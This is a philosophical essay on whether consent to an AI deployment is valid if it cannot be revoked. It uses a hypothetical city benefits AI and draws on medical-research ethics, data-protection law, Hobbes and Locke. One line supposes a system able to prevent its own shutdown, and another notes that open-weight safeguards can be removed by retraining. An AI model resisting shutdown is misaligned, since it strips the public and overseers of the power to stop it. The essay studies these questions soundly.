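# Irreversibility of AI deployment and the possibility of withdrawing consent

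## What would it mean to consent to an AI deployment and then withdraw that consent?

To deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to put it to work where its outputs or actions affect people, as when a bank grants loans on an AI's recommendation or a city lets an AI handle benefit claims. Many of the people affected never chose the system, and some would decide their cases differently. Consent is the usual answer to this problem in ethics and politics, because people may do things to one another by agreement that would otherwise be wrong. But deployments can be hard to end, because staff leave, contracts run for years, and copies of the software spread. One argument is that if people agree to an AI whose values differ from theirs and later find that they cannot get rid of it, their agreement was worth nothing, because consent means something only if they can withdraw it.

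This worry predates AI. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) traces it to David Collingridge's dilemma about technology in general. People can shape a new technology early on, but they don't yet know its social effects. By the time they do, the technology is often so entrenched that they can hardly overcome the bad effects. Van de Poel concludes that introducing a new technology is a kind of experiment on society, and he lists sixteen conditions for doing it acceptably, including that someone can stop the experiment and that its subjects can withdraw from it.

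### Consent as permission

Consent here is an act or attitude by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, gives the example of a haircut, since cutting someone's hair is wrong unless they consent. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes the same event as the customer releasing the hairdresser from a duty to leave their hair alone.

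Healey distinguishes consent as permission from consent as agreeing to take on duties, as a contractor does, and from consent as accepting an authority such as the state. All three matter when a city buys an AI. The city signs a contract with a supplier, and the residents (more or less) accept the city council's authority, but neither fact shows that a woman claiming housing benefit has permitted an AI to judge her claim.

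According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to what someone does to them under a particular description of it. A resident who agrees to "faster decisions" has not obviously agreed to "refusals whenever the paperwork looks like a fraudster's", even if the same system delivers both.

Consent is valid when it creates a moral permission. The usual conditions are that the person is informed, uncoerced and competent. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds a limit on content, noting that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely someone made it. AI raises few special problems about competence, since most of the people in question are capable adults, but it raises more about whether they are informed and uncoerced.

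Van de Poel doubts that people can be informed about a really new technology, because the information a rational person would want sometimes does not exist yet. Medical ethics is more permissive. According to the newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, patients can give informed consent to a treatment with unknown side effects if they are unknown only because the science is at an early stage. So ignorance alone probably does not invalidate consent to an AI, as long as nobody is hiding anything, but it does make people more likely to change their minds later.

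Coercion is roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they consent. A claimant who must accept the AI's decision or go without money is in a slightly different position, which philosophers call a "no choice" situation. The encyclopedia entry gives a reason to doubt that a lack of decent alternatives voids consent by itself: a sick rich person whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death can still validly agree to take it. European data-protection law is stricter. The European Data Protection Board's *Consent under GDPR* (2026) treats consent as invalid if people will suffer negative consequences for refusing, and it names the imbalance of power between employer and employee as a reason to doubt that consent is valid. The relation between a city and a claimant who needs money for next month's rent is surely no more equal.

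Withdrawing, or revoking, consent ends a permission given earlier, so what it allowed must stop. Withdrawal is not retroactive, so if a customer leaves halfway through a haircut, the part already done does not become an assault. In medicine, an intervention becomes impermissible when a competent patient changes her mind, even if she repeatedly agreed to it before. Under data-protection rules, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the organization must then stop the processing.

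That rule covers permission to use a person's data, not permission to subject the person to a system's decisions. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that when people withdraw consent to the use of their data after a model has learned from it, a trace of the data stays in the model and continues to influence its outputs. Withdrawing consent to a deployment does not require removing that trace, as long as the system no longer decides anything, but it usually requires stopping the system for everybody.

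### Three things people mean by "irreversible"

An irreversible act, such as amputating a leg, is one whose effects nobody can undo. The patient can still withdraw consent until the operation begins, which is why consent to irreversible acts is common and often valid.

An irrevocable permission is meant to hold even if the person who gave it later objects. Sun's main example is a real case in which a woman named Jessica, about to try a canyon swing, told her boyfriend Clayton that he would need to push her if she could not jump. At the edge she insisted that she did not want him to push her, but he did, and afterwards she was glad of it. She had tried to make her permission permanent, even though nothing about the fall itself was. Sun denies that she could do this where her own body was at stake, but sees no problem with gifts being irrevocable.

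In the remaining case, withdrawal is possible but ruinous. The only obstacle to using the right to withdraw is the exit cost, which is what it takes to stop using a system and replace it. When that cost is high enough, the right exists only formally. The word "revocable" is best kept for permissions that can be withdrawn in practice.

*Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) defines a technology as reversible if people can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. Both are matters of degree. A country might close its reactors and still have the radioactive waste. A city might switch off its benefits AI and be unable to restore a home to a family that lost it after a wrongful refusal. Or the city might easily repair every wrongful refusal with back pay but struggle to stop using the AI because it no longer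 employs anyone who could take over the work. Bergen's two conditions cover only what a society is able to do, and an argument about consent must also address whether the people affected still permit the technology.

### Models, weights and divergent values

What an AI model does depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can cut off access. Open weights are weights published for anyone to download, copy and change.

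*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers who keep their weights private often control their models through special training, classifiers that screen content and enforcement of their usage rules. Screening and enforcement depend on the developer controlling access to the model, which it can no longer do once the weights are open. Nobody can recall the weights after release, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), and users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

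Release and deployment are therefore different events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. One release can lead to thousands of deployments by people with no connection to each other. A city that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can switch that copy off at any time, but copies elsewhere will keep running.

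Here, an AI has divergent values if it is disposed to make choices that the people it affects would reject on reflection. A stable pattern in its choices is enough, whether or not it feels or believes anything. The more familiar term is misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Divergence is always relative to particular people, so a system can do exactly what its owner ordered and still diverge from the values of the people it judges. A claimant's anger at losing does not prove divergence if she would accept the rule once she was calm. A misread date of birth does not prove it either, because correcting the mistake would suit the AI's priorities as well as hers.

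### The city and its benefit claims

Suppose a city lets an AI decide claims for housing and income support. The AI can approve claims, refuse them and stop payments, and caseworkers review few of its decisions. Any such system will sometimes pay a cheat and sometimes refuse a person in need. Most residents, if they thought it over, would accept a fair amount of cheating so that fewer families go without. The AI instead gives more weight to preventing fraud than to helping families in need, perhaps because its training data recorded the frauds that investigators caught and very little about what happened to families after a refusal. It is not malfunctioning, but when the two goals conflict, it makes choices the residents would not. The council explained the system in good faith, and residents approved it by majority vote.

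The residents don't all see the matter the same way. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to choose between public servants and an AI that decided benefit claims faster but, in most of the trade-offs, wrongly rejected more of them. On a scale of 0 to 100, claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide in the American study and 5.7 points less willing in the British one. When non-claimants guessed how claimants would answer, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 in the British one, even though the British study paid them for good guesses. These gaps are small, but claimants were more reluctant across all the trade-offs in both studies. A city-wide majority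 could therefore approve an AI that claimants would turn down, while sincerely believing that claimants were happy with it.

Consent could come from the user, the institution or the public. The user is the caseworker, who can agree to the system's terms and perhaps decline to use it. The institution is the city, which buys the system and can end the contract. The public includes the claimants, who may never see the program, and everyone else who lives with its results. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public space, counts residents, workers and visitors among those affected, along with identifiable users. A purchaser's agreement does not automatically cover all these people. Van de Poel would rely on approval by a democratically legitimate body instead of asking each person, which works only if that body can speak for the claimants.

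### When withdrawal is real

The residents may change their minds two years later. Their withdrawal is real only if someone can stop the system, is entitled to stop it, can bear the consequences of stopping it, and can judge freely whether to do so. This list is a way to organize the question, not an established doctrine, but van de Poel's framework contains something close to each condition: the possibility of stopping, a clear division of responsibility for stopping, the avoidance of lock-in, and information for the people concerned.

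The ability to stop is the most physical of the four. If the city uses a hosted model, the supplier can cut off access and the city can stop sending claims. This ability is lost if copies of the system run where nobody can reach them, or if the system can prevent its own shutdown.

Law and contract determine who is entitled to have an AI deployment stopped. The Dutch government once used a system called SyRI to detect welfare fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts that a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI in February 2020, finding that it breached people's right to respect for their private and family lives, and the system ended. The people SyRI profiled could not shut it down themselves and needed an institution with the authority to order it stopped.

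Good intentions are most likely to fail when withdrawing consent has harmful consequences. The EDPB expects organizations to show that people can withdraw consent to data processing without detriment. If our imaginary city has dismissed its caseworkers, switching the AI off would leave claims unpaid for months, because the city has no fallback, meaning a working alternative, human or technical, that can take over.

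Amsterdam tested its Smart Check algorithm on live benefit applications for a few months in 2023. The algorithm used 15 data points to flag applications for investigation, and an employee then checked the result, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The research platform openresearch.amsterdam reports that the algorithm appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But the Rainforest Journalism Fund, on its page about a press investigation of the project, reports that some biases remained, including against women, and that this ultimately led the city to scrap the system. *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) treats the project as a failure, but the city succeeded in withdrawing the system, and did so fairly easily, because the algorithm had never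 decided a claim by itself and people were still doing the investigating.

The people who decide whether to stop the system must also be able to judge it freely, a condition that is easier to overlook. They need to form their view without threats or manipulation, and with some information that doesn't come through the system. Suppose the council judges its AI by a monthly figure for "fraud prevented" that counts every refusal. The AI will then appear to be doing better if it turns away more families in need, and the council will see no reason to act. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) ties the consent of the governed to the public's ability to raise problems collectively after a system is in use. Such reports would give the council separate evidence to check the monthly figure against.

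The four may also be split among different parties. The supplier can stop the system, the council is entitled to order the supplier to stop it, and the claimants bear the consequences of the gap in service. Each party might then truthfully say that withdrawal is possible, even though none of them could bring it about alone.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument that consent to a deployment needs a way out runs as follows.

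1. Putting an AI with divergent values in charge of decisions that matter greatly to people wrongs them, unless they permit it themselves or through someone entitled to act for them.
2. A permission with such high stakes is valid only while it is open to withdrawal.
3. The power to withdraw matters more when an AI's values diverge from people's own, because they learn what they have permitted largely by living under it.
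4. A permission is open to withdrawal only if someone can stop the system, is entitled to stop it, can bear the cost, and judges freely whether to stop it.
5. Economic dependence, entrenchment in institutions, public release of weights and loss of the ability to switch a system off can each defeat at least one of these conditions, and they tend to set in unless someone works to prevent them.
6. So, unless someone keeps such a deployment revocable, the people it affects do not validly consent to it, and it wrongs them.

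The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4 alone. Premise 3 supports premise 2, and premise 5 makes the conclusion urgent, since an argument about irrevocable deployments would have no practical importance if deployments stayed revocable on their own.

Premise 1 is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that nobody thinks a change in traffic rules needs each citizen's consent, even when it has a large effect on accident rates, and a benefits system might be more like a traffic rule than like surgery. The same entry gives premise 2 some support by suggesting that people may be unable to validly consent to a clinical trial that they cannot leave. If van de Poel is right that new technologies are experiments on society, a deployment that people cannot leave seems similar to such a trial.

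On a harsher reading of the conclusion, consent to a deployment that will foreseeably become permanent is void from the start, and every refusal the city's AI issued lacked the claimants' permission. On a milder reading, the consent was valid at first and lapsed when withdrawal became impossible, say when the last caseworker left. Sun's verdict on Jessica, that her permission to push was valid until she took it back, is closer to the milder reading.

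## Must consent be revocable to be valid?

Premise 2 of the argument, that a high-stakes permission is valid only while it can be withdrawn, sounds like common sense. Almost everyone thinks a person may change her mind about a haircut or an operation before it happens, but philosophers have seldom asked why. The answer matters for AI because some explanations of the power to withdraw consent would also apply to a city's benefits system, while others would apply only to the human body.

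### Why a later "no" defeats an earlier "yes"

In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) describes two people who withdraw their consent but will later say that it would have been fine to go ahead. Alfred has asked a friend to pierce his ear, but loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. Bethany has told an acquaintance that he may take a shortcut across her lawn, but takes the offer back when she wrongly comes to believe that he stole her garden gnome. Dougherty takes it as obvious that going ahead would still be wrong in both cases, and asks why.

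His principle is that, outside binding contracts, people must respect someone's well-formed present dissent even if she gave well-formed consent in the past. Dissent is well-formed when the person is in a suitable state of mind. Odysseus, driven insane by the sirens' song, cannot cancel his earlier order to be kept tied to the mast. Philosophers disagree about whether he could cancel it if a gentler song had changed his goals but left him sane. Other considerations can also override the duty to respect dissent. For example, a man running from a violent mob may cross Bethany's lawn even if she objects.

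People could have treated consent as final once given, the way they treat promises. If Alfred promises to help a friend move house, he cannot release himself by saying he takes it back.

Dougherty thinks the obvious explanation, that respecting Alfred's autonomy means letting him decide what happens to his ear, assumes what it needs to explain. Alfred also made last week's decision, so a friend who acted on it would still be letting him run his own life. Nobody thinks people lose their autonomy when they keep a promise or stick to a plan, even though they are following a past decision.

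Another explanation treats Alfred last week and Alfred today as separate moral beings, neither of whom can consent for the other. That would explain why today's dissent overrides last week's consent, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. It would be wrong to tattoo a willing customer who will enjoy the tattoo for years and then regret it, because the later customer never agreed. Nobody could make a binding promise either, since last week's Alfred could no more bind today's Alfred than he could bind Bethany.

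Dougherty therefore stops looking for a feature of each individual case and asks whether people would be better served if everyone followed the rule that present dissent prevails or the rule that initial consent is final.

If present dissent overrides earlier consent, people can use what they learn after consenting and act on values that have matured since. If initial consent is final, people can make firm commitments, so Alfred gets his earring and his friend can plan the day. The two rules are closer in merit than they look, because each has a workaround. Where initial consent is final, Bethany can say that the acquaintance may cross her lawn on Tuesday only if she still wants him to. Where present dissent overrides it, Alfred can promise not to back out and agree to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does.

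People will sometimes forget the workarounds, so the comparison depends on which mistakes are worse. A patient who cannot make her consent final might get cold feet and miss an operation. Irrevocable consent could leave people in the position of Antonio, who was deeply in love and told his boyfriend that he could enter his home whenever he liked, shortly before the two became bitter enemies. Dougherty worries more about cases like Antonio's, but he admits that this is not decisive, because it is hard to tell without empirical evidence how careful people would become if their consent were final.

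He chooses between the rules by how easily other people can follow them. People can usually find out whether someone consents now by asking her, but they must rely on memory to find out what she consented to earlier. In his example, Maria has had several drinks and invites Daniel home for sex, meaning that she might still change her mind, and by the time they arrive she has changed it. If initial consent were final, her refusal would count only if her words in the bar had been conditional. Daniel could misremember them, or pretend to, and it would be hard to prove otherwise in court. If present dissent overrides earlier consent, he cannot reasonably be mistaken about whether she consents once she says "no".

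By the same reasoning, Dougherty thinks some contractual consent should be irrevocable. A written contract makes clear what each party agreed to, and firm commitments let people make exchanges that benefit both. He thinks consent should be irrevocable when the other party relies heavily on it and the person who gave it has little to lose by keeping to it. For example, many landlords cannot evict a tenant at will. Contracts of indentured servitude fail this test because the servant has so much to lose.

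Dougherty acknowledges that his explanation is incomplete without a broader moral theory on which people ought to follow useful rules, and such theories are controversial. The explanation also makes revocability depend on the balance of benefits and drawbacks. The example of Alfred's ear is therefore not enough to extend it to AI; anyone extending it has to show that the balance is the same there.

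### What Jessica could not know, and what she could not sign away

Sun defends a firmer view, but only about high-stakes permissions over the body. Jessica told Clayton to push her off the canyon edge if she could not jump, trying to give him a permission that she could not cancel by refusing later. Her earlier instruction and her gladness afterward might each seem to excuse the push.

Sun thinks it is irrelevant whether people are glad afterward. She imagines a patient with a broken nose who refuses any cosmetic work during the repair. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does some anyway. The patient loves his new nose, but the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

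The earlier instruction is harder to dismiss, because Jessica was calmer when she gave it and terrified when she took it back. In a similar case, where a patient has agreed to surgery without anesthetic and then in pain and fear asks the surgeon to stop, Dougherty finds it plausible that the surgeon may carry on. Sun disagrees, arguing that pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw and that people tend to underestimate them in advance. She adds that acting on a person's body without consent is a much worse mistake than leaving them alone when they had agreed, so the standards for giving consent should be high and the standards for withdrawing it low.

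Sun then gives two arguments that nobody can make such a permission permanent. One, the argument from informed consent, starts from the premise that people need to know more when more is at stake, and making a permission irrevocable raises the stakes. Shoppers check a sweater more carefully when the store takes no returns. Jessica could watch dozens of videos of canyon swings and talk to friends whose partners had pushed them, but she could not learn in advance how she herself would feel at the edge. Sun compares her to a woman who has tried on a dress and knows everything about it. The designer asks the woman to commit to wearing it, unaltered, to a gala in a year's time, but by then she may be pregnant or dislike the style.

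Jessica's consent was valid until she withdrew it, even though she could not make it irrevocable. She knew enough to permit a push, but not enough to permit one no matter what happened. By contrast, a patient who agrees to surgery without knowing what it involves has not validly consented at all.

A skeptic could reply that this makes irrevocable consent only a kind of badly informed consent, and that a sufficiently predictable person might avoid the problem. Sun tries to show that irrevocable consent has a further problem, using an argument from bodily integrity. She borrows from Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall the idea that the body is where a person's subjective experience meets the rest of the world. She argues that consent protects bodily integrity as well as autonomy, and that protecting one does not always protect the other.

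Sun's main evidence is a case in which a woman tells her relatives, while she is well, to get her into a hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, even against her will. She has a breakdown, they do as she asked, and she begs them to let her out. Her pleas are not autonomous, and her relatives are right to ignore them. Yet they feel something like guilt, and Sun thinks the feeling is apt because they have infringed something that mattered even though she was not thinking clearly. If consent protected only autonomy, her earlier instruction would settle the matter and her pleas would not matter. Sun concludes that nobody has the authority to deny their own future self the ability to protect their body.

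The argument depends a good deal on how we interpret the relatives' guilt, which might only be distress at hurting someone they love. It also doesn't support an absolute prohibition. Sun accepts that the relatives acted rightly all things considered, but denies that the woman's earlier consent justified the confinement. They need another justification, such as saving her life.

Sun thinks property is different, and she mentions gifts as permissions that can be irrevocable without any problem. This is consistent with Bethany's right to close her lawn, because she kept the lawn and only let someone walk on it, while someone who gives a gift hands over the thing itself and has no right left to waive or reclaim.

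### Can people give up the right to withdraw?

John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be allowed to sell himself into slavery. His reasoning, as Chwang (2008) summarizes it in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, was that giving up all of one's future freedom defeats the purpose of protecting freedom. But the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that a free system would let people sell themselves. If rights exist to protect choices, it is odd to deny people the choice to give up a right.

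The dispute has had more practical importance in medical research, since hardly anyone wants to be a slave. Most research codes let participants leave at any time without penalty. The Nuremberg Code of the 1940s was narrower, and let a subject end the experiment only once continuing seemed impossible to him. Chwang thinks participants may sometimes waive the right to leave. He imagines a study of a safe drug so expensive that the study is worthless if anyone removes the measuring clip from their finger within five minutes of taking it. Without a guarantee that participants will keep the clip on, the study won't happen, and those who would have benefited from it will miss out.

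Chwang does not think that a right becomes more valuable when its holder cannot trade it. For example, he can give up his right to sleep in on Saturdays by agreeing to volunteer at a soup kitchen. If autonomy is the reason for letting participants leave, it is also a reason for letting them decide whether to keep that option. He also does not object to a waiver being irreversible. Doctors amputate legs with patients' consent, and irreversibility calls for greater care in making sure that the patient really wants the operation.

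Chwang does not dispute Mill's conclusion about slavery. A participant who waives the right to withdraw gives up a small part of her freedom until the study ends, much as an employee does for a salary. A study that lasted all her life and severely restricted what she could do would be different, but he thinks such research would be impermissible anyway.

The finger-clip case seems to show that a participant can do wrong by leaving, but it is less clear that a researcher would be entitled to hold her hand still for the remaining three minutes. Chwang expects that fines would often be easier to enforce than continued participation, and a participant who can leave by paying a fine can still revoke her consent. Dougherty can explain the case without appealing to irrevocable permission. The participant promises not to withdraw, and if she breaks her promise she acts badly, but the researcher must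 let go of her finger.

McConnell (2010) takes the opposite side from Chwang in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*. One of his examples is people who have already completed a survey. They may still have an interest in withdrawing, because they might have come to object morally to the study and want no part in it. If this is right, the interest in withdrawing does not depend on anyone touching the participant's body.

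Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, leave open whether the right to withdraw can be waived, but their discussion is perhaps the most useful for AI. They observe that nobody may physically force participants to stay in a trial, regardless of research codes, so the dispute is over whether participants may be penalized for leaving. They reject the idea that research, like sex, requires continual consent. A furniture maker who agrees to make 500 beds for a hotel pays a penalty if he fails to deliver on time. Anyone who thinks research requires continual consent must either object to his contract, and to most of commerce, or explain why research is different.

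Schaefer and Wertheimer think research is different for several reasons that reinforce each other. Investigators know far more than participants about the risks. Even with equal knowledge, participants could not predict how burdensome a study would feel. Researchers can protect themselves against withdrawals by recruiting extra people, whereas a participant cannot spread her risk by joining twenty trials. Society gives the body special protection, and a right to leave helps the public trust research. Where most of these reasons are absent, the right to withdraw weakens. If participants have finished an experimental treatment and have only questionnaires left, Schaefer and Wertheimer find it sensible to let them agree to a financial penalty for not completing them. *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (Capell, Wynia et al., 2021) similarly proposes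 making passive follow-up mandatory, as long as the consent process tells participants about it in advance.

There is also a practical argument against letting participants waive the right to withdraw. A minimum wage would do nothing for workers if employers could ask them to waive it, since every employer who wanted to pay less would ask. Researchers could likewise require a waiver from anyone who wants to join a study. Participants usually can't negotiate the terms of a consent form, so they would get nothing in exchange.

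### Pig kidneys and lifelong monitoring

The strongest case for waiving the right to withdraw comes from xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, cells or tissues into people. A pig kidney might carry an infection that spreads to the recipient's family and then to the public, so American federal rules have called for lifelong surveillance of recipients. Spillman and Sade (2007), in *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation*, argued that this surveillance in effect abolishes the right to withdraw after the transplant, and that researchers should make the waiver explicit.

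*Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation and Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Spillman and Sade, 2025) describes rules under which doctors periodically take specimens from the recipient of an animal organ until she dies, and someone must store them for at least 50 years. Removing the organ might reduce the danger of a later infection but would not eliminate it. Spillman and Sade suggest a "Ulysses contract", in which a person commits her future self to treatment or monitoring that she may later refuse, but they point out that nobody has worked out how to enforce the monitoring, short of draconian quarantine laws. Doctors have documented no case of a human catching the pig virus that caused early alarm, and developers have deleted its DNA from the newest pigs. Spillman and Sade therefore want regulators to keep reviewing the lifelong monitoring requirement and to shorten it if the evidence allows.

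Maschke, Gusmano and Gordon (2025), in *Recommendations for First-in-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials*, argue instead that participants should agree to monitoring when they enroll, but that researchers should let them leave later and refuse further tests. If participants who leave then develop suspicious symptoms, public health officials can use standard measures. Bobier, Rodger and colleagues (2024), in *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial*, warn that the ethical and legal obstacles to requiring a waiver of that right may make trials unjustifiable, while allowing withdrawal may put the public at serious risk.

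This dilemma is less serious once the justification for monitoring is clear. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* (2026) recommends that trial protocols distinguish leaving the research from ongoing public health responsibilities. A recipient can stop being a research subject while officials still test her blood. If officials are entitled to test her, it is because she might infect others, and her earlier consent adds little to that justification. A traveler with a dangerous infection may likewise have to stay in quarantine without ever having agreed to it. Telling the recipient before the operation that the tests may continue without her consent would be more honest than claiming afterward that she is still consenting.

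### Withdrawal in data-protection law

Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to premise 2 than any other law. It gives people the right to withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time. An organization may not ask for consent while planning to continue the processing on another legal ground if people withdraw it.

Nicosia, in *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, considers an employee who lets her company use her photograph in its marketing and later withdraws consent. The company removes the picture from its online channels within 24 hours, but it has already distributed thousands of printed brochures internationally. Nicosia argues that if the company knew when it planned the print run that it could not honor a withdrawal, the original consent may not have been valid. She notes that no European guidance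 or regulator's decision directly addresses this point, so the law does not yet clearly establish the strong form of the premise that consent must be revocable to be valid. She advises organizations in this position to consider a different legal ground, such as "legitimate interest", to avoid promising people control they will not have. If consent is the right ground, the company should explain before anyone signs that withdrawal will not bring the brochures back.

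Trained AI models resemble the brochures, though one person's data is harder to isolate in them. *Can AI be Consentful?* points out that a person can consent to the use of her data in a moment but cannot withdraw that consent as quickly, because removing her influence on the model would mean retraining it completely, which is expensive and might not fully work. Companies that deploy a model often have no access to the original training data, so they may be unable to tell whose consent they are relying on. Consent to the use of donated stem cells is similarly hard to withdraw because, as *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) explains, laboratories can multiply a cell line indefinitely, distribute it around the world and turn it into many derivatives.

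Nicosia's advice about choosing another legal ground can be adapted to the city. If a council foresees that residents will be unable to get rid of a benefits AI, it could stop telling them that the system rests on their consent and defend it on other grounds, such as the council's legal authority or the system's results. The council would then have to justify the system on those grounds, which might be difficult if the AI refuses benefits to families whom the residents would have helped.

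### Surgery, gift, contract or standing power

How much of this carries over to AI depends on what the residents permit when they approve the system.

Residents might be permitting something like surgery. An amputation is permanent, yet a patient can validly consent to it, so permanence alone cannot be what is wrong with a deployment. The comparison fits a city that uses an AI once, say to recalculate every claim and then delete the old records. Residents could stop the process until the AI ran. After that, there would be nothing left to permit, and they could complain about the result but not about a continuing lack of consent. Chwang's demand for greater care would apply, and premise 2 would add nothing further.

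An ordinary benefits AI differs from an amputation because it assesses new claims every day. After an amputation, the surgeon does nothing more to the patient that needs the patient's permission, but the city keeps sending claims to the AI and its officials keep stopping payments on the AI's advice. Each of these acts affects a claimant and would be wrong without permission.

A defender of permanent deployments might compare switching on an AI that nobody can later switch off to Clayton's push, and the AI's later decisions to Jessica's fall. Neither of them could stop the swing after the push, and if Jessica had consented up to that moment, shouting "stop" on the way down would not have made the push a wrong. This reply is plausible if nobody can stop the system, because then nobody is ignoring the residents' withdrawal, and any wrong must lie in the decision to switch it on. But it does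 not help a city whose staff still carry out the AI's decisions. Unlike Clayton once Jessica was falling, they could still stop, though stopping would have downsides.

Treating the deployment as a gift works for things that residents or the city can give away. If the city donates its old computers to the supplier, it can hardly demand them back after changing its mind, and neither of Sun's arguments applies. But a claimant who lets an AI judge her claim has not given away an object. She still has her right to a fair decision next month, just as Bethany still has her lawn.

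The contract between the city and its supplier is a more natural comparison. Dougherty's test would allow a three-year term, since the supplier relies on it when hiring engineers and the city loses only money by keeping to it. Schaefer and Wertheimer's furniture maker is in much the same position. But the result is different for claimants, who are not parties to the contract and could lose their homes if the city keeps using the AI. Although the contract can settle what the city owes the supplier for leaving, it isn't evidence that a claimant still permits the AI to judge her.

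The remaining possibility is that a deployment creates a standing power, an authority to make repeated decisions about people, including decisions nobody can yet describe. Guardians and governments have such powers, and Hobbes and Locke disagreed in part over whether people can give one away permanently. This description fits the benefits AI best, and it makes a weaker form of Mill's argument relevant. Chwang could defend waivers in research because participants give up little and studies end. A claimant under the AI is far from enslaved, and a caseworker would have had power over her claim anyway. But her rent depends on the decision, and if the deployment is permanent, neither she nor her neighbors can ever change who or what makes it.

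Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons apply well here. The supplier knows more about the AI than claimants will, and nobody can predict exactly what living under it will be like. The supplier can also spread its risk by selling to many cities, while a claimant lives in only one and has rent to pay. Sun's paper is limited to the body, but its argument from informed consent also applies because it doesn't depend on physical contact. A resident who approves the AI while she has a job may understand exactly how it works and still not know that she will be applying for help herself in two years. Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants overestimate claimants' willingness to let an AI decide, which suggests that she would also misjudge how she would feel about it as a claimant.

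Bodily integrity has little bearing on housing claims, but it would matter more for an AI that controlled a patient's sedation or a brain implant. Spillman and Sade expect that removing such an implant would often leave the person worse off than before she received it, so exercising even a firm right over one's own body can cause serious harm.

Dougherty's case for flexibility is at least as strong for a benefits system as for an earring, but his point about errors may support the opposite rule when a whole city consents. Alfred can say in a few seconds whether he still wants his ear pierced, while a city needs a vote to find out whether its residents still want the AI. The earlier vote that approved the AI is on the record, so nobody has to remember it. For a whole population, the rule that initial consent is final might therefore be easier to follow, unless the city gives residents a regular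 way to say that they have changed their minds.

The milder reading of the conclusion, on which consent lapses only when withdrawal becomes impossible, seems right for a system that residents could have stopped in its first year but no longer can. It is less convincing for a system that nobody could ever have stopped. A patient facing an amputation also gets only one chance to decide, but she can roughly foresee life without a leg, whereas the residents would be permitting years of decisions that nobody can yet describe. They would need the kind of knowledge that Jessica needed to permit a push no matter what happened. If Sun is right that people do not have this knowledge, the residents' consent is probably invalid from the start.

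## Can a whole public consent, and who could withdraw on its behalf?

A city cannot withdraw consent to an AI as simply as one person can, because its residents may disagree. Some want the benefits of the AI, some want it gone, many have no opinion, and others have moved in since the vote. Anyone who gives or withdraws consent for the city therefore needs a rule about whose decision counts for everybody. Philosophers have argued about such rules for centuries, because governments also make decisions about people who never personally agreed to them.

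### Hobbes and Locke on taking power back

Thomas Hobbes thought that a people could authorize a ruler but could not take the authorization back. In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, the eighteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines a crowd who promise one another to treat as their own the acts of whichever person or assembly the majority chooses. He argues that subjects who depose the sovereign break these promises. The sovereign promised nothing, so it cannot break the agreement or forfeit its power by ruling badly. People who voted against the sovereign must accept the result. Nobody can accuse the sovereign of injustice, because they agreed to treat its acts as their own and would be accusing themselves.

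If the residents had authorized their benefits AI in this way, a family that lost its housing support would count as having refused its own claim. Three chapters later, in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes lets a man resist people who come to kill him and says that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, but neither exception would help the family much.

Hobbes makes the authorization permanent mainly because he thinks the alternative is war. If subjects claimed that the sovereign had broken an agreement and the sovereign denied it, no judge would have authority over both, so they would have to settle the dispute by force. This reason does not apply to the city, where courts and voters have authority over the AI, and residents who switch it off go back to caseworkers and long queues. It might apply to an AI so necessary that switching it off would cause general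 disorder, but people who saw that coming would have a good reason to stop before reaching that point.

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) treats political power as a trust. People hand it over for a purpose, and holders who manifestly neglect or oppose that purpose forfeit the power, which the people may then place elsewhere. Because neglect is enough, nobody has to show bad intentions. An AI that prevents fraud at the expense of families in need arguably neglects the purpose of a benefits system, even if the council and the supplier acted in good faith. But the neglect must be manifest, which is hard to show if the council publishes only a figure for "fraud prevented".

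Locke also argues against waiting for a system to turn bad before worrying about how to end it. He writes that telling people they may act like free men once their chains are on is "rather Mockery than Relief", and that they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal make a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They argue that the public may lose the chance to shape the effort to build AGI if it does not do so now.

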